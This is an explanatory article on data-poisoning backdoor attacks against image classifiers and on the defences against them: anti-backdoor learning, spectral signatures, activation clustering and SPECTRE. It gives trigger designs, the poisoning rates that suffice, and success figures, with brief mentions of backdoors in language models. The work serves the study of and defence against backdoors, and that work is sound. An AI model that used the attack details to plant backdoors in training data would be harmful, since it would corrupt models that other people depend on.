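# Training clean models on poisoned data: anti-backdoor learning, spectral signatures, and how they differ from backdoor detection

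## How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

After a backdoor attack, a machine-learning model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input carries a hidden signal. An attacker who can reach the finished model may plant the backdoor by editing its weights. An attacker with much less access can use data poisoning, slipping a few altered samples into a dataset that somebody else will train on. Data poisoning threatens anyone who gathers images from the web, buys labelled data or accepts contributions from strangers. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, point out that neural networks need so much data that the people training them often cannot vet it properly.

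Most later papers start from an example in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a classifier for American street signs that recognized stop signs correctly but classified them as speed limit signs when they had a particular sticker on them. With triggers such as a yellow Post-it note, accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than 1%. The attacker was a dishonest contractor who trained the model for the customer. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the attack works even though the attacker can only insert training samples and knows neither the model nor the rest of the data.

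### A patch and a wrong label

CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset of 50,000 small training photos, with 5,000 in each of ten classes, and 10,000 test photos. Suppose an attacker adds the same small patch to the corner of 500 training photos of frogs, trucks, dogs and so on, and labels them all "airplane". Somebody else then trains a classifier on the full dataset in the usual way. The trained model classifies an ordinary photo of a frog correctly, but it classifies nearly any photo with the patch, including one of a frog, as an airplane.

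The network learns the backdoor through normal training, which adjusts its weights to lower its loss. The loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the image's label in the dataset. Thousands of correctly labelled photos teach the network to associate frogs with the label "frog", so the frog in a patched photo doesn't help it predict "airplane". Because the same patch appears in all 500 patched photos, learning to associate it with "airplane" greatly lowers the loss on all of them.

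Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, tested how well a trigger works on its own. They poisoned GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, with 200 marked images (0.5% of the dataset), all from a single class. When they pasted the mark onto random pictures that belonged to none of the classes, the model put 98.7% of them in the attacker's chosen class. On real signs from across the dataset, the mark worked only 54.6% of the time, presumably because a real sign's content still favors its true class. Drawing poisoned images from more classes helped the attacker more than adding images from the same class. Using 2,000 poisoned images from one class raised the success rate on real signs to 67.1%, while using 2,000 from ten classes raised it to 95.8%.

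The patch in the CIFAR-10 example is the trigger, the pattern that makes a backdoored model give the attacker's answer. "Airplane" is the target class, and the 500 altered photos are the poisoned samples. The poisoning rate is their share of the data, but papers calculate it differently. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) divides by the size of the whole training set, which makes the rate in the example 1%. Tran and colleagues divide by the size of the target class, which makes it 10%. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) also divide by class size in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, and warn that 6% of one CIFAR-10 class is only 0.6% of the dataset. Readers who don't know the denominator can therefore misread a poisoning rate by a factor of ten on CIFAR-10, and by more on a dataset with more classes.

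The attacker in the example also changed the labels, so a person looking at a poisoned photo would see a frog labelled as an airplane. This is a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. This is harder because a network can learn to recognise a patched airplane from its wings and the sky behind it, so training does little to make it rely on the patch. Turner and colleagues tried simply adding a patch to correctly labelled images. Even with a quarter of the target class patched, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one of ten target classes. Clean-label attacks that work make the images harder to recognise from their content or poison a larger share of the class.

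### Measuring a backdoor

Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary test inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class, counting only inputs that do not belong to that class already. Turner and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\left[\, f(T(x)) = t \;\middle|\; y \neq t \,\right]$$

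where $f$ is the model, $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger applied, $y$ is its true label and $t$ is the target class.

The condition $y \neq t$ matters because it excludes images that already belong to the target class. If the target is "airplane", classifying a patched airplane as an airplane is no evidence of a backdoor. If such images counted, a flawless, clean model would score 10% on a test set with ten equal classes. Not every definition includes the condition. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a recent survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), defines the rate over all test inputs.

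Even with the condition, the ASR can be above zero for a clean model, because clean models make mistakes too. Tran and colleagues ran their triggered test images through a network trained only on clean data. It classified between 0% and 8% of them as the target class, depending on the pair of classes. Where the clean figure is 8%, a defence that lowers the ASR to 8% has removed the backdoor's entire effect on that measure.

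Computing the ASR directly requires the trigger, so only the attacker, or a researcher playing the attacker, can do it. Someone who has just trained on a suspect dataset does not have the trigger.

### The attacks that researchers use as tests

A handful of attacks recur throughout the literature on defences. They differ mainly in what the trigger looks like, and whether the labels change.

- BadNets puts the same small, visible patch on every poisoned image and changes the label.
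- Blend, from Chen and colleagues, lays a faint pattern over the whole image and changes the label.
- SIG, from Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, adds a faint sinusoidal pattern, visible if at all as soft stripes, and leaves the label correct.
- CL, the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues (some papers write LC), combines a patch with slight changes that make the image harder to classify from its content. The label stays correct.
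- Dynamic, or IAB, from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, computes a different trigger for each input. A trigger made for one image mostly fails on another.
- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bends the image very slightly and adds nothing to it.
- ISSBA, from Li and colleagues, adds invisible noise that differs from sample to sample. Some papers call it SSBA.
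- TaCT, from Tang and colleagues, has a trigger that works only on images from source classes the attacker has picked. In one test on traffic signs it moved 97% of marked images from the source class to the target class, and 12.1% of marked images from other classes.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that covers all eight attacks, sorts them by these properties and by what the attacker must control. Six require control of only the training data. Dynamic and WaNet, as first published, assume that the attacker also runs the training, whereas a person who trains on somebody else's dataset runs it themselves. Researchers therefore have to adapt these two for use as poisoning attacks. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) adapted Dynamic by using the original, already trained trigger generator to produce a fixed poisoned dataset. Results against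 "Dynamic" in such experiments concern this adapted attack, which may be weaker or stronger than the original.

### How little poison is enough

The same paper by Li, Koren and colleagues plots ASR against poisoning rate for six attacks on CIFAR-10. Four of the six reach nearly 100% ASR when 0.5% of the training set is poisoned, which is 250 images out of 50,000. At 1%, the four dirty-label attacks, including BadNets, Blend and Dynamic, all score above 97%, while the two clean-label attacks score much lower, with 62% for SIG and 54% for CL. The near-100% figure therefore applies mostly to dirty-label attacks, although an attack that works half the time is still harmful.

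Other experiments succeeded with even lower poisoning rates. Turner and colleagues reproduced BadNets on CIFAR-10 and found it very effective with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the dataset. Chen and colleagues achieved an ASR above 90% with about 50 poisoned photos in a face-recognition dataset of around 600,000, or less than one in ten thousand.

However, the amount of poisoned data needed varies between attacks. Tran and colleagues used very small triggers, some only a single pixel, and planted 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 for each attack. In their main results, the ASR ranged from 74% to nearly 100%, depending on the trigger and the classes involved, and doubling the number of poisoned images raised the lowest rate to about 90%. SIG needs far more. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Barni and colleagues found that the attack weakened rapidly when they poisoned less than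 a fifth of the target class, or roughly 1,200 images.

Testing the finished model is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the test set contains no triggers and so measures only behaviour that the attacker didn't change. Tran and colleagues report test accuracies of 92% to 93% for their backdoored CIFAR-10 models, against 92.67% for a model trained on clean data. Turner and colleagues also saw no apparent effect on accuracy, except when they poisoned every image in the target class. Gu and colleagues had earlier described a hypothetical customer who checks the model on held-out data before accepting it, and the backdoored model passes that check.

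The results in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* look like an exception. Clean accuracy falls from 89% to between 81% and 86% in most cases when 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set is poisoned. Poison alone probably doesn't explain this, because the BadNets model is no more accurate at a poisoning rate of 1% than at 10%. The drop would also be hard to use as a warning, because someone with only the suspect dataset has no clean model to compare with, and 85% is an unremarkable score for a small network.

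Inspecting the training data helps more, but not enough. Turner and colleagues hid 100 dirty-label samples among 50,000 images and trained a classifier on 1,024 known-clean images. They then ranked the whole dataset by how poorly each label matched that classifier's prediction. The 300 worst matches included about 20 of the poisoned images. Inspecting those 300 is worthwhile, but it leaves about 80 poisoned images in the dataset, and about 75 are enough to plant the backdoor.

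This kind of search depends on wrong labels, which clean-label attacks don't use, and subtler triggers are hard to see. When Nguyen and Tran asked people to tell altered images from genuine ones, the participants misjudged 38.6% of the warped images, compared with 8.7% of those with a patch.

### What defenders can exploit

Defences that work on the training data or the training process rely on two regularities. The first is that networks tend to learn the link between trigger and target class quickly, so the loss on poisoned samples usually drops early in training. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot easily avoid this, because a trigger that is harder to learn would need more poisoned samples or succeed less often.

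The other regularity appears inside the network. A classifier processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. The list from one of the later layers is the image's latent representation. Tang and colleagues take it from the layer just before the final one, which converts it into class scores; Tran and colleagues take it slightly earlier. Among samples labelled with the target class, the representations of the poisoned ones often form a separate group, because the network classifies them by the trigger and the others by their content. TaCT is meant to blur that separation. Its trigger works only on certain kinds of image, so the network cannot classify by the trigger alone.

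## What the defender controls before, during and after training

To use either of these regularities, a defender needs the training data and the means to train a network on it. The early drop in loss appears only during training, and comparing the latent representations of a class's training samples requires the samples themselves. Someone who has only downloaded a finished model has neither, so the choice of defence depends first on what the defender controls.

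Suppose a company buys 50,000 labelled photos of road signs to train a classifier. A dishonest worker at the supplier has edited the same small sticker into 250 of the photos and labelled them all "speed limit". The company doesn't know about the edits, but it knows it can't vouch for the supplier. It has different options while it has only the photos, while it trains the classifier, once training is finished, and once drivers' cameras start sending pictures to the classifier.

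### Which attackers the training-stage defences assume

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li and colleagues distinguish three types of attacker: one who only poisons the training data, one who also manipulates the training procedure, and one who directly edits the finished model's parameters. Their method, ABL, targets the first type. So do training-stage defences in general, which are procedures that take a possibly poisoned dataset and return a model that should have no backdoor. The worker at the photo supplier is an attacker of this first type.

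Papers differ on how much this attacker knows. Tran and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture and the training algorithm. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the attacker can change the dataset freely but knows nothing beyond it, except in a separate test where the attacker knows about the defence. A defence tested only against uninformed attackers has passed an easier test. In both papers, however, the attacker cannot interfere with the training itself. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes the same assumption for models that take in images and text together.

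The defender needs to control training because these defences rely on signals that the training run produces, and whoever controls the run can alter them. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), for example, looks for samples with unusually low loss. Li and colleagues wrote in 2021 that an attacker might evade it by keeping the loss on poisoned samples high, but they knew of no way to do this without manipulating the training procedure.

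An attacker who edits the weights leaves no trace in the dataset. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks on the memory of a running system, including one that plants a backdoor by flipping a single bit. The road-sign company could therefore remove every poisoned photo, train a clean classifier and still end up running a backdoored one. It needs different precautions against such attacks, such as checking that the deployed file is identical to the one it trained.

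Li and colleagues expect ABL to benefit companies, research institutes and government agencies that can afford to train their own models but rely on outside data, as well as cloud services that train models for customers. People who download finished models can't use it. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, that these users usually have no access to the model's training data, so they can't clean it.

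Many developers download a model and then train it further on data from another source, so they face two possible attackers. A training-stage defence can deal with the new data, but the downloaded model may already contain a backdoor. Abbasi and colleagues cite several demonstrations of such backdoors surviving in models built from the downloaded one.

### Four positions

| The defender | What the defender can inspect | Is a clean reference set necessary? | What the procedure returns | What can still go wrong |
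|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds the dataset | every sample and label, and a trial model trained on them | for some methods | a list of suspect samples | missed poison stays in the data, and clean samples may be lost |
| controls the training run | the data, plus each sample's loss and latent representation throughout training | often not | a new model | the backdoor may survive unnoticed, or accuracy may fall |
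| has only a finished model | the weights, and the model's response to any input the defender can supply | usually | a verdict on the model, or a repaired model | a verdict removes nothing, and a repaired model's backdoor may return |
| sees only incoming queries | each input and the model's output | for some methods | a rejected input, or a safer output | the model keeps its backdoor, and any triggered input that gets through can set it off |

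**Holding the dataset.** The company has the photos but hasn't yet trained its classifier. Most methods at this stage train a trial model on the suspect data and study how it treats each sample. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) says that dataset purification happens before training, whereas *TED++* (2025) says that it analyses samples after training. Both are right, because the analysis comes after the defender trains the trial model and before they train the one they will use.

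FLARE trains a trial model on the suspect dataset, collects unusual activations from all the hidden layers, and looks for a tight cluster of samples that share them. In the FLARE paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, training the trial model took 1,365 seconds and the analysis took another 180. A company using FLARE needs enough computing power for this even if somebody else will train the final model, which is a common arrangement. Abad and colleagues describe customers who send their data to an online service to fine-tune a closed model. These customers can neither control the training nor inspect the result, so they can keep the poison out only by cleaning the data first.

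Some sample detectors also need a clean reference set, a small set of samples the defender knows are unpoisoned. *SCR* (2026) requires one even though its defender controls the training. FLARE doesn't, and neither does the method in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025). Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani warn in that paper that a clean set may be hard to get and could itself be corrupted. The road-sign company could photograph and label a few hundred signs itself, but a hospital that needed expert diagnoses for rare diseases would find this much harder.

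A list of suspected images can help the company clean its data and trace the worker who supplied them. But the list may miss some poisoned images. Hou and colleagues poisoned 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images with the Blend attack and tested several detectors. SCALE-UP found 98.5% of the poisoned images, but the 73 or so it missed were enough to give a retrained model an attack success rate of 91%. The list can also include many clean images. On a version of CIFAR-10 with no poison in it, SCALE-UP flagged 31% of the images, while FLARE flagged 0.01%. A company that doesn't know whether its data is poisoned has to consider both missed poison and false alarms.

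**Controlling the training run.** If the company trains the classifier itself, it can follow the loss on each photo, set some photos aside, or change the loss function partway through, besides examining a trial model. It gets a classifier it can use rather than a list of suspicious photos. Neither ABL nor the decoy-shortcut method needs a clean reference set. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, call training without such a set the most practical setting, but also exceptionally difficult.

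The remaining danger is that the company can't tell whether the defence has worked, because it doesn't have the trigger. Hou and colleagues, who had the trigger, tested ABL against Blend on two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the model kept 91% accuracy, but the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes and larger images, ABL eliminated the attack but reduced accuracy from 67% to 39%. The company would notice the lost accuracy as soon as it ran its ordinary test photos through the model, but it would probably miss the surviving backdoor, which is the more dangerous failure.

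Some defenders have only the finished model. A carmaker might buy a classifier without the photos used to train it, and the company that trained it would be in much the same position if it had deleted them. Such a defender may never see the trigger, because copies of it appear in the poisoned dataset and in triggered queries, while the model's weights contain only its effects.

Some methods try to reconstruct the trigger from those effects. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020) summarizes one of them, Neural Cleanse, which searches for small changes to inputs that make the model give a particular answer. If one class needs an unusually small change, the model probably has a backdoor to that class. The carmaker can then send the model back, but the search doesn't remove the backdoor, so the sticker still works if the carmaker uses the model anyway.

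Other methods return a repaired model. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the defender has the model's parameters and a small clean reference set resembling the training data. The attacker may have poisoned the data or controlled the whole training process. Repair can therefore address attackers that training-stage defences exclude from their threat models, but the need for clean data is a constraint. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) finds that most leading repair methods depend on such data.

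During training, ABL's unlearning step uses poisoned samples that the method has found in the dataset. To apply that step to CIFAR-10 models that were already trained, Li and colleagues first had to reconstruct trigger patterns using Neural Cleanse and 500 clean images. The attack success rate of BadNets then fell from 100% to 0.12%, with almost no change in accuracy. SIG's fell from 100% to 3.2%, but accuracy dropped by almost four percentage points. A low attack success rate doesn't guarantee that a backdoor has been permanently removed. Hou and colleagues cite later experiments in which backdoors persisted through repair and could be reactivated.

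The trainer and the recipient of a model can sometimes use the same defence. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a second, "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger in a language model, then train the model to ignore that trigger, which also weakens the unknown backdoor. Someone training a model can include the dummy backdoor in the training data, and someone who has received a model can plant it afterwards. Both must know what kind of behaviour the attacker wants, but they don't need to know the attacker's trigger.

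Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work after training, compared with 33% that work during it. They consider post-training defence a worst case for the defender, since the attack has already succeeded, and call for more work on earlier stages. But a carmaker that has only the model's weights can use only post-training defences.

**Seeing only incoming queries.** Now suppose the carmaker doesn't receive the weights either, and sends pictures to the company's classifier over the internet. It can still put a filter in front of the service. STRIP, a well-known filter, blends each picture with several clean ones and compares the classifier's predictions for the blends. For an ordinary picture, the predictions usually vary. If they hardly change, something in the picture is probably overriding everything else, and STRIP flags it.

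STRIP needs some clean images but not the training data. *ODPure* (2026), a defence for models that locate objects in images, is designed for stricter conditions, in which the defender can only submit inputs and read outputs, and has neither the training data nor examples of the trigger. It is also meant to neutralize the trigger's effect so that the system can keep working.

A filter has to work every time, because the model behind it still has the backdoor. It also adds delay and sometimes rejects harmless inputs. Abbasi and colleagues warn that attackers can get around filters with triggers that vary from input to input, or that survive the changes a filter makes. If the filter catches a triggered picture and the carmaker passes it on, the company can copy the sticker onto other photos and finally measure the attack success rate of its classifier.

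### Why the same method has several names

Hou and colleagues sort defences into five groups, which fit the four positions well:

- Dataset purification finds and removes poisoned samples before the final training.
- Poison suppression changes the training process so that poisoned samples have less influence.
- Model-level detection judges whether a finished model has a backdoor.
- Backdoor mitigation removes the backdoor from a finished model.
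- Input-level detection catches triggered inputs when the model is in use.

Other papers, such as *TimeGuard* (2026), sort defences by time into pre-training, in-training, post-training and inference-time defences. "Pre-training" here means before any training, not the pretraining of large language models.

Papers have placed spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, in several of these categories. Li and colleagues divide earlier defences into "detection" and "erasing", and list it under detection on the grounds that the model still has to be purified afterwards. But the algorithm that Tran and colleagues published also removes the most suspicious samples, retrains the network from scratch and returns it. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) calls the method dataset filtering, and Abad and colleagues list it as an in-training defence, next to ABL.

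The confusion extends to SPECTRE, a successor to spectral signatures. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses it for "data purification", whereas Zhao and Wressnegger cite it among runtime defences that filter out abnormal inputs. Zhao and Wressnegger also use "anti-backdoor learning" to mean any training-time defence, so a paper that uses the phrase may not be about ABL. Labels can also shift within one paper, as when Hou and colleagues discuss ABL's isolation of suspect samples under dataset purification, then compare the complete method with techniques for removing backdoors from models.

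Classifying a defence by what it returns is more useful than calling it "detection" or "purification", because both terms are ambiguous unless their object is named. A detector may look for poisoned samples, backdoored models or triggered inputs. Purification can mean cleaning a dataset, as in FLARE, or repairing a finished language model, as in *DUP* (2025). A sample detector returns a list of suspect samples, but if somebody deletes them and retrains, the whole procedure returns a model and belongs with the training-stage defences. Aseervatham and colleagues' method returns both the list and the model.

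A defender can also use the same list of suspected samples to produce a model in more than one way. Hou and colleagues built two models using FLARE's list of suspected BadNets samples in CIFAR-10. For the first, they deleted the suspects and retrained from scratch, which gave an attack success rate of 0.6% and an accuracy of 94%. For the second, they made the backdoored model unlearn the suspects and trained it further on the remaining data, which gave an attack success rate of 0.4% and an accuracy of 93%.

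Both approaches worked because FLARE had found all the poisoned samples. When a defender finds only some of them, the choice of approach can determine whether the backdoor is removed. Li and colleagues used ABL to isolate 500 images from a CIFAR-10 training set that contained 5,000 BadNets samples. When they deleted the 500 and retrained, the attack success rate stayed at 100%, because about 4,500 poisoned images were still in the data. When they used the same 500 images for unlearning, the rate fell to 3%.

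## Filtering the dataset and retraining: spectral signatures

A defender who plans to delete suspicious samples and retrain has to find most of the poisoned samples without knowing the trigger. The best-known filter is spectral signatures (Tran et al., 2018). For each class, the method finds the direction in which the samples' latent representations vary most, then removes the samples farthest from the class mean in that direction.

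### The algorithm, step by step

The defender starts with the suspect dataset and a guess, ε, at the largest share of a class that an attacker could have poisoned. The procedure is then as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset in the usual way. This network will have the backdoor, if there is one.
2. Run every sample labelled as a given class through the network, and record its latent representation $R(x_i)$.
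3. Compute the class's average representation $\bar{R}$ and subtract it from each sample's. This is called centring.
4. Stack the centred representations as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector $v$. This is the direction in which the samples are most spread out.
5. Give each sample an outlier score, the square of its centred position along that direction:

$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$$

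6. Remove the samples with the highest scores, taking 1.5 times as many as the guess allows for. In a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images, a guess of 5% means removing 375.
7. After doing this for every class, train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The defender has to filter every class because any of them could be the target. The new network must start from random weights because the first one has already learned the backdoor.

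Suppose ten samples with two-dimensional representations have the label "airplane". Eight are clean and form a square around the origin, at (1, 1), (1, 0), (1, −1), (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, −1). The other two are poisoned and lie at (5, 0). The average of all ten is (1, 0), so centring moves every point one unit to the left. The squared horizontal positions now add up to 46 and the squared vertical positions to only 6, so the spread is greatest in the horizontal direction. Each poisoned sample scores 4² = 16, while the clean samples score 0, 1 or 4. If the defender correctly guesses that there are two poisoned samples, the algorithm removes three samples, including both poisoned ones and one of the clean ones that scored 4.

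If we stretch the clean samples vertically by a factor of ten, (1, 1) becomes (1, 10). The horizontal total is still 46, but the vertical total is now 600, so the algorithm scores the samples by their vertical position. Both poisoned samples score 0, and the algorithm removes three clean ones. The poisoned samples are as far from the average clean sample as before, but the algorithm misses them because the clean samples now vary so much vertically.

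### Why poisoned samples can stand out

The method works when the poison itself creates the direction of greatest spread. A covariance matrix describes how much a set of points varies in each direction. Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned, the clean and poisoned representations have covariances $C_{\text{clean}}$ and $C_{\text{poison}}$, and the gap between their means is $\Delta$. The covariance of the whole class is then

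$$C_{\text{class}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,C_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,C_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The first two terms are the variation within each group. The last term comes from the distance between the groups and adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ along the line joining their means, but none perpendicular to it. In the first toy example, ε is 0.2 and the distance between the means is 5, so the poison adds a variance of 4 in the horizontal direction, where the clean samples contribute only 0.6.

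Tran and colleagues prove how large a gap is enough. Suppose that neither group's variance exceeds $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

then some distance along $v$ separates the groups almost completely. Less than a share ε of the clean samples lies beyond it, and less than a share ε of the poisoned samples lies within it.

The proof first uses the condition to show that the last term of the covariance is large enough to pull $v$ to within about 35 degrees of the line between the two means. It then uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean, to show that most of each group lies close to its own mean along $v$. The first toy example meets the condition because its squared gap is 25 and the bound is 22.5. The stretched version has the same gap but a bound of 2,250, so it fails the condition.

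The required gap grows as the poison becomes rarer, because a few samples add little variance even if they lie far away. The gap must be about 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 24.5σ when 1% is, which is roughly 50 images in a CIFAR-10 class. Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant 6, and their finite-dataset version of the result uses 10. A smaller constant would lower both figures, but rarer poison would still require a wider gap.

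The mathematics doesn't guarantee that a network will produce such a gap. Tran and colleagues argue that training should produce one, because the trigger alone is strong evidence for the label, so training amplifies its effect on the representation. Their experiments support this. When they applied the method directly to the pixels, the signal was too weak to detect. Simpler statistics also worked poorly on the representations. The lengths of the clean and poisoned vectors overlapped substantially, and projecting the vectors onto a random direction did not separate the two groups.

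### The results of 2018

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. They used eight pairs of source and target classes, with a single pixel or a small X or L shape as the trigger.

The poison increased the spread of the representations along $v$, which the top singular value measures. Including marked airplanes among the images labelled "bird" raised this value from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second singular value rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. Including marked cars among the images labelled "cat" raised the top value from 1,017 to 1,884.

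If each class contained 500 poisoned images, the shift in the class average implies a gap of roughly 4σ for the birds and 5σ to 6σ for the cats, while the proof requires about 8σ at that poisoning rate. The scores still clearly separated clean from poisoned images in the paper's plots, so the method can work with smaller gaps than the theory requires.

The table shows some of the main results. The last column shows how often a network trained only on clean data assigned triggered images to the target class.

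| Target class | Poisoned images planted | Left after filtering | ASR before | ASR after retraining | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 250 | 57 | 74.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| bird, same trigger | 500 | 7 | 89.8% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| cat | 250 | 24 | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| frog | 250 | 10 | 88.8% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| horse | 250 | 0 | 99.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| cat, different trigger | 250 | 0 | 98.6% | 8.3% | 8.0% |

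In all 16 main runs, the retrained network's ASR was within about one percentage point of the clean network's, and its accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%. In the first row, the filter missed 57 of the poisoned images, almost a quarter, but these were too few to plant that backdoor again.

The filter missed more poisoned images when the attack was weaker. In the main runs with an attack success rate below 90%, it left between 7 and 57 poisoned images, and in the others it left at most three. This fits the theory, since a network that has barely learned the trigger should separate the triggered images less clearly from the rest.

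Tran and colleagues also tested whether a class with a lot of natural variety could hide the poison, as in the stretched toy example. They merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and added marked cars to it. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. When they put marked pets among the automobiles, the filter left at most six poisoned images. Merging two kinds of animal evidently did not add enough variety to hide the poison, but this result may not hold for classes with many more kinds of image.

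### What the defender has to choose

The method removed the backdoor when Tran and colleagues applied it to many of the network's later layers. They report results for the second-to-last residual unit, a block of layers near the end of the network, because it removed the most poisoned samples on average. A defender can't choose a layer this way, because counting the poisoned samples removed requires knowing which samples are poisoned.

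The original spectral signatures algorithm uses only the top singular vector. This works well when the poisoned samples all differ from the clean ones in the same way and by a large amount. An attacker can spread the signature over several directions by putting different marks on different groups of poisoned samples. A defender can respond by using more singular vectors, but some of these will reflect only natural variation within the class.

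The number of images the filter removes depends on the defender's guess at the poisoning rate. If an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class and the defender expects at most 125, the filter will remove 188 images from that class. Even a perfect ranking would leave 312 poisoned images, more than Tran and colleagues needed for most of their attacks. A high guess is safer against the backdoor but discards more clean data.

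The defender loses clean data even when there is no attack, because the algorithm always removes a fixed number of samples from every class. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran the method on an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 training set. It discarded 15% of the data, the amount the rule removes when the defender guesses that 10% of each class is poisoned, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%. When they tested it with 150 poisoned images and set the guess to match, it discarded only 4% to 5% of the clean data.

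The filter can discard more clean data when a dataset has more classes, because it removes the same number of images from each class. That number may be small compared with the whole dataset but can be a large part of a rare class. GTSRB, for example, has 43 classes of traffic sign, some much smaller than others. When Qi and colleagues poisoned between 0.3% and 0.5% of it with the mislabelled images that plant a backdoor, the filter discarded between 18% and 25% of the clean data.

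### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed sorting each class into two groups instead of ranking its samples. Like spectral signatures, the method starts by training a network on the suspect data and collecting latent representations from the last hidden layer. It compresses each representation to ten numbers, then uses the k-means clustering algorithm to form the two groups.

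K-means produces two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender still has to judge them. The paper offers three ways to do this:

- Compare the sizes. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, and at worst 70 to 30, whereas poisoned classes split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one.
- Compute a silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Poisoned classes usually scored higher, but not always by enough for a fixed threshold to work.
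- Train a new network without the suspect cluster, then use it to classify the samples in that cluster. If it classifies most of the supposed speed limit signs as stop signs, the cluster is probably poisoned.

The last test was the most reliable in the paper's experiments, but it is slow, and it depends on the poisoned images having wrong labels. A clean-label attack would probably pass it, since the new network should recognise a marked airplane as an airplane.

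For dirty-label attacks, the test also suggests the correct labels, so the defender can relabel the poisoned samples and continue training the original network on them. On MNIST this took 14 passes over the relabelled samples, whereas retraining from scratch took 80 passes over the full dataset. Test error on the poisoned and clean data fell from above 30% to below 2% for every class.

With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of the samples correctly, compared with 58.6% when clustering raw pixels. It made no mistakes on a set of traffic signs, or on film reviews in which the attacker had added a made-up signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative. But at least a tenth of the target class was poisoned in all these tests. With less poison, k-means may instead split the class along some natural difference.

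*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) tested activation clustering on CIFAR-10 with a single-pixel trigger. The experimenters always specified which cluster contained the larger share of poison, so the method did not have to identify it. Activation clustering removed 375 of 500 poisoned images, but only 54 of 250 and 11 of 125 in the tests with fewer poisoned images.

### SPECTRE: removing the clean variation first

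Spectral signatures did no better at low poisoning rates in the same experiments. With 125 truck images labelled "deer", equal to 2.5% of the number of clean deer images, the attack succeeded 63% of the time before filtering. The filter removed about 188 images, none of them poisoned, and the attack succeeded 83% of the time on the retrained network. Hayase and colleagues attribute the rise to the loss of clean samples, but each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may have contributed.

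The cause was the same as in the stretched toy example. The poisoned samples differed from the clean ones in a direction in which clean samples varied little, so the top singular vector pointed elsewhere. Hayase and colleagues found that signatures commonly lie in such directions.

The SPECTRE method whitens the representations, which means it rescales them so that the clean samples vary equally in every direction. In the toy example, whitening would undo the vertical stretch and leave the poisoned samples farthest out again.

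Whitening requires the mean and covariance of the clean samples, but the defender doesn't know which samples are clean. If the defender used the covariance of the whole class, poison included, the whitened samples would vary equally in every direction, and no direction would stand out. SPECTRE therefore uses robust statistics, methods for estimating the properties of a dataset when somebody may have corrupted part of it. It replaces the scoring step of spectral signatures with four steps.

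The representations in these experiments had 4,096 dimensions, but each class had only about 5,000 samples. The number of samples needed for a reliable robust estimate grows with the square of the number of dimensions. SPECTRE therefore compresses the representations to their top $k$ singular directions, with $k$ at most about 100.

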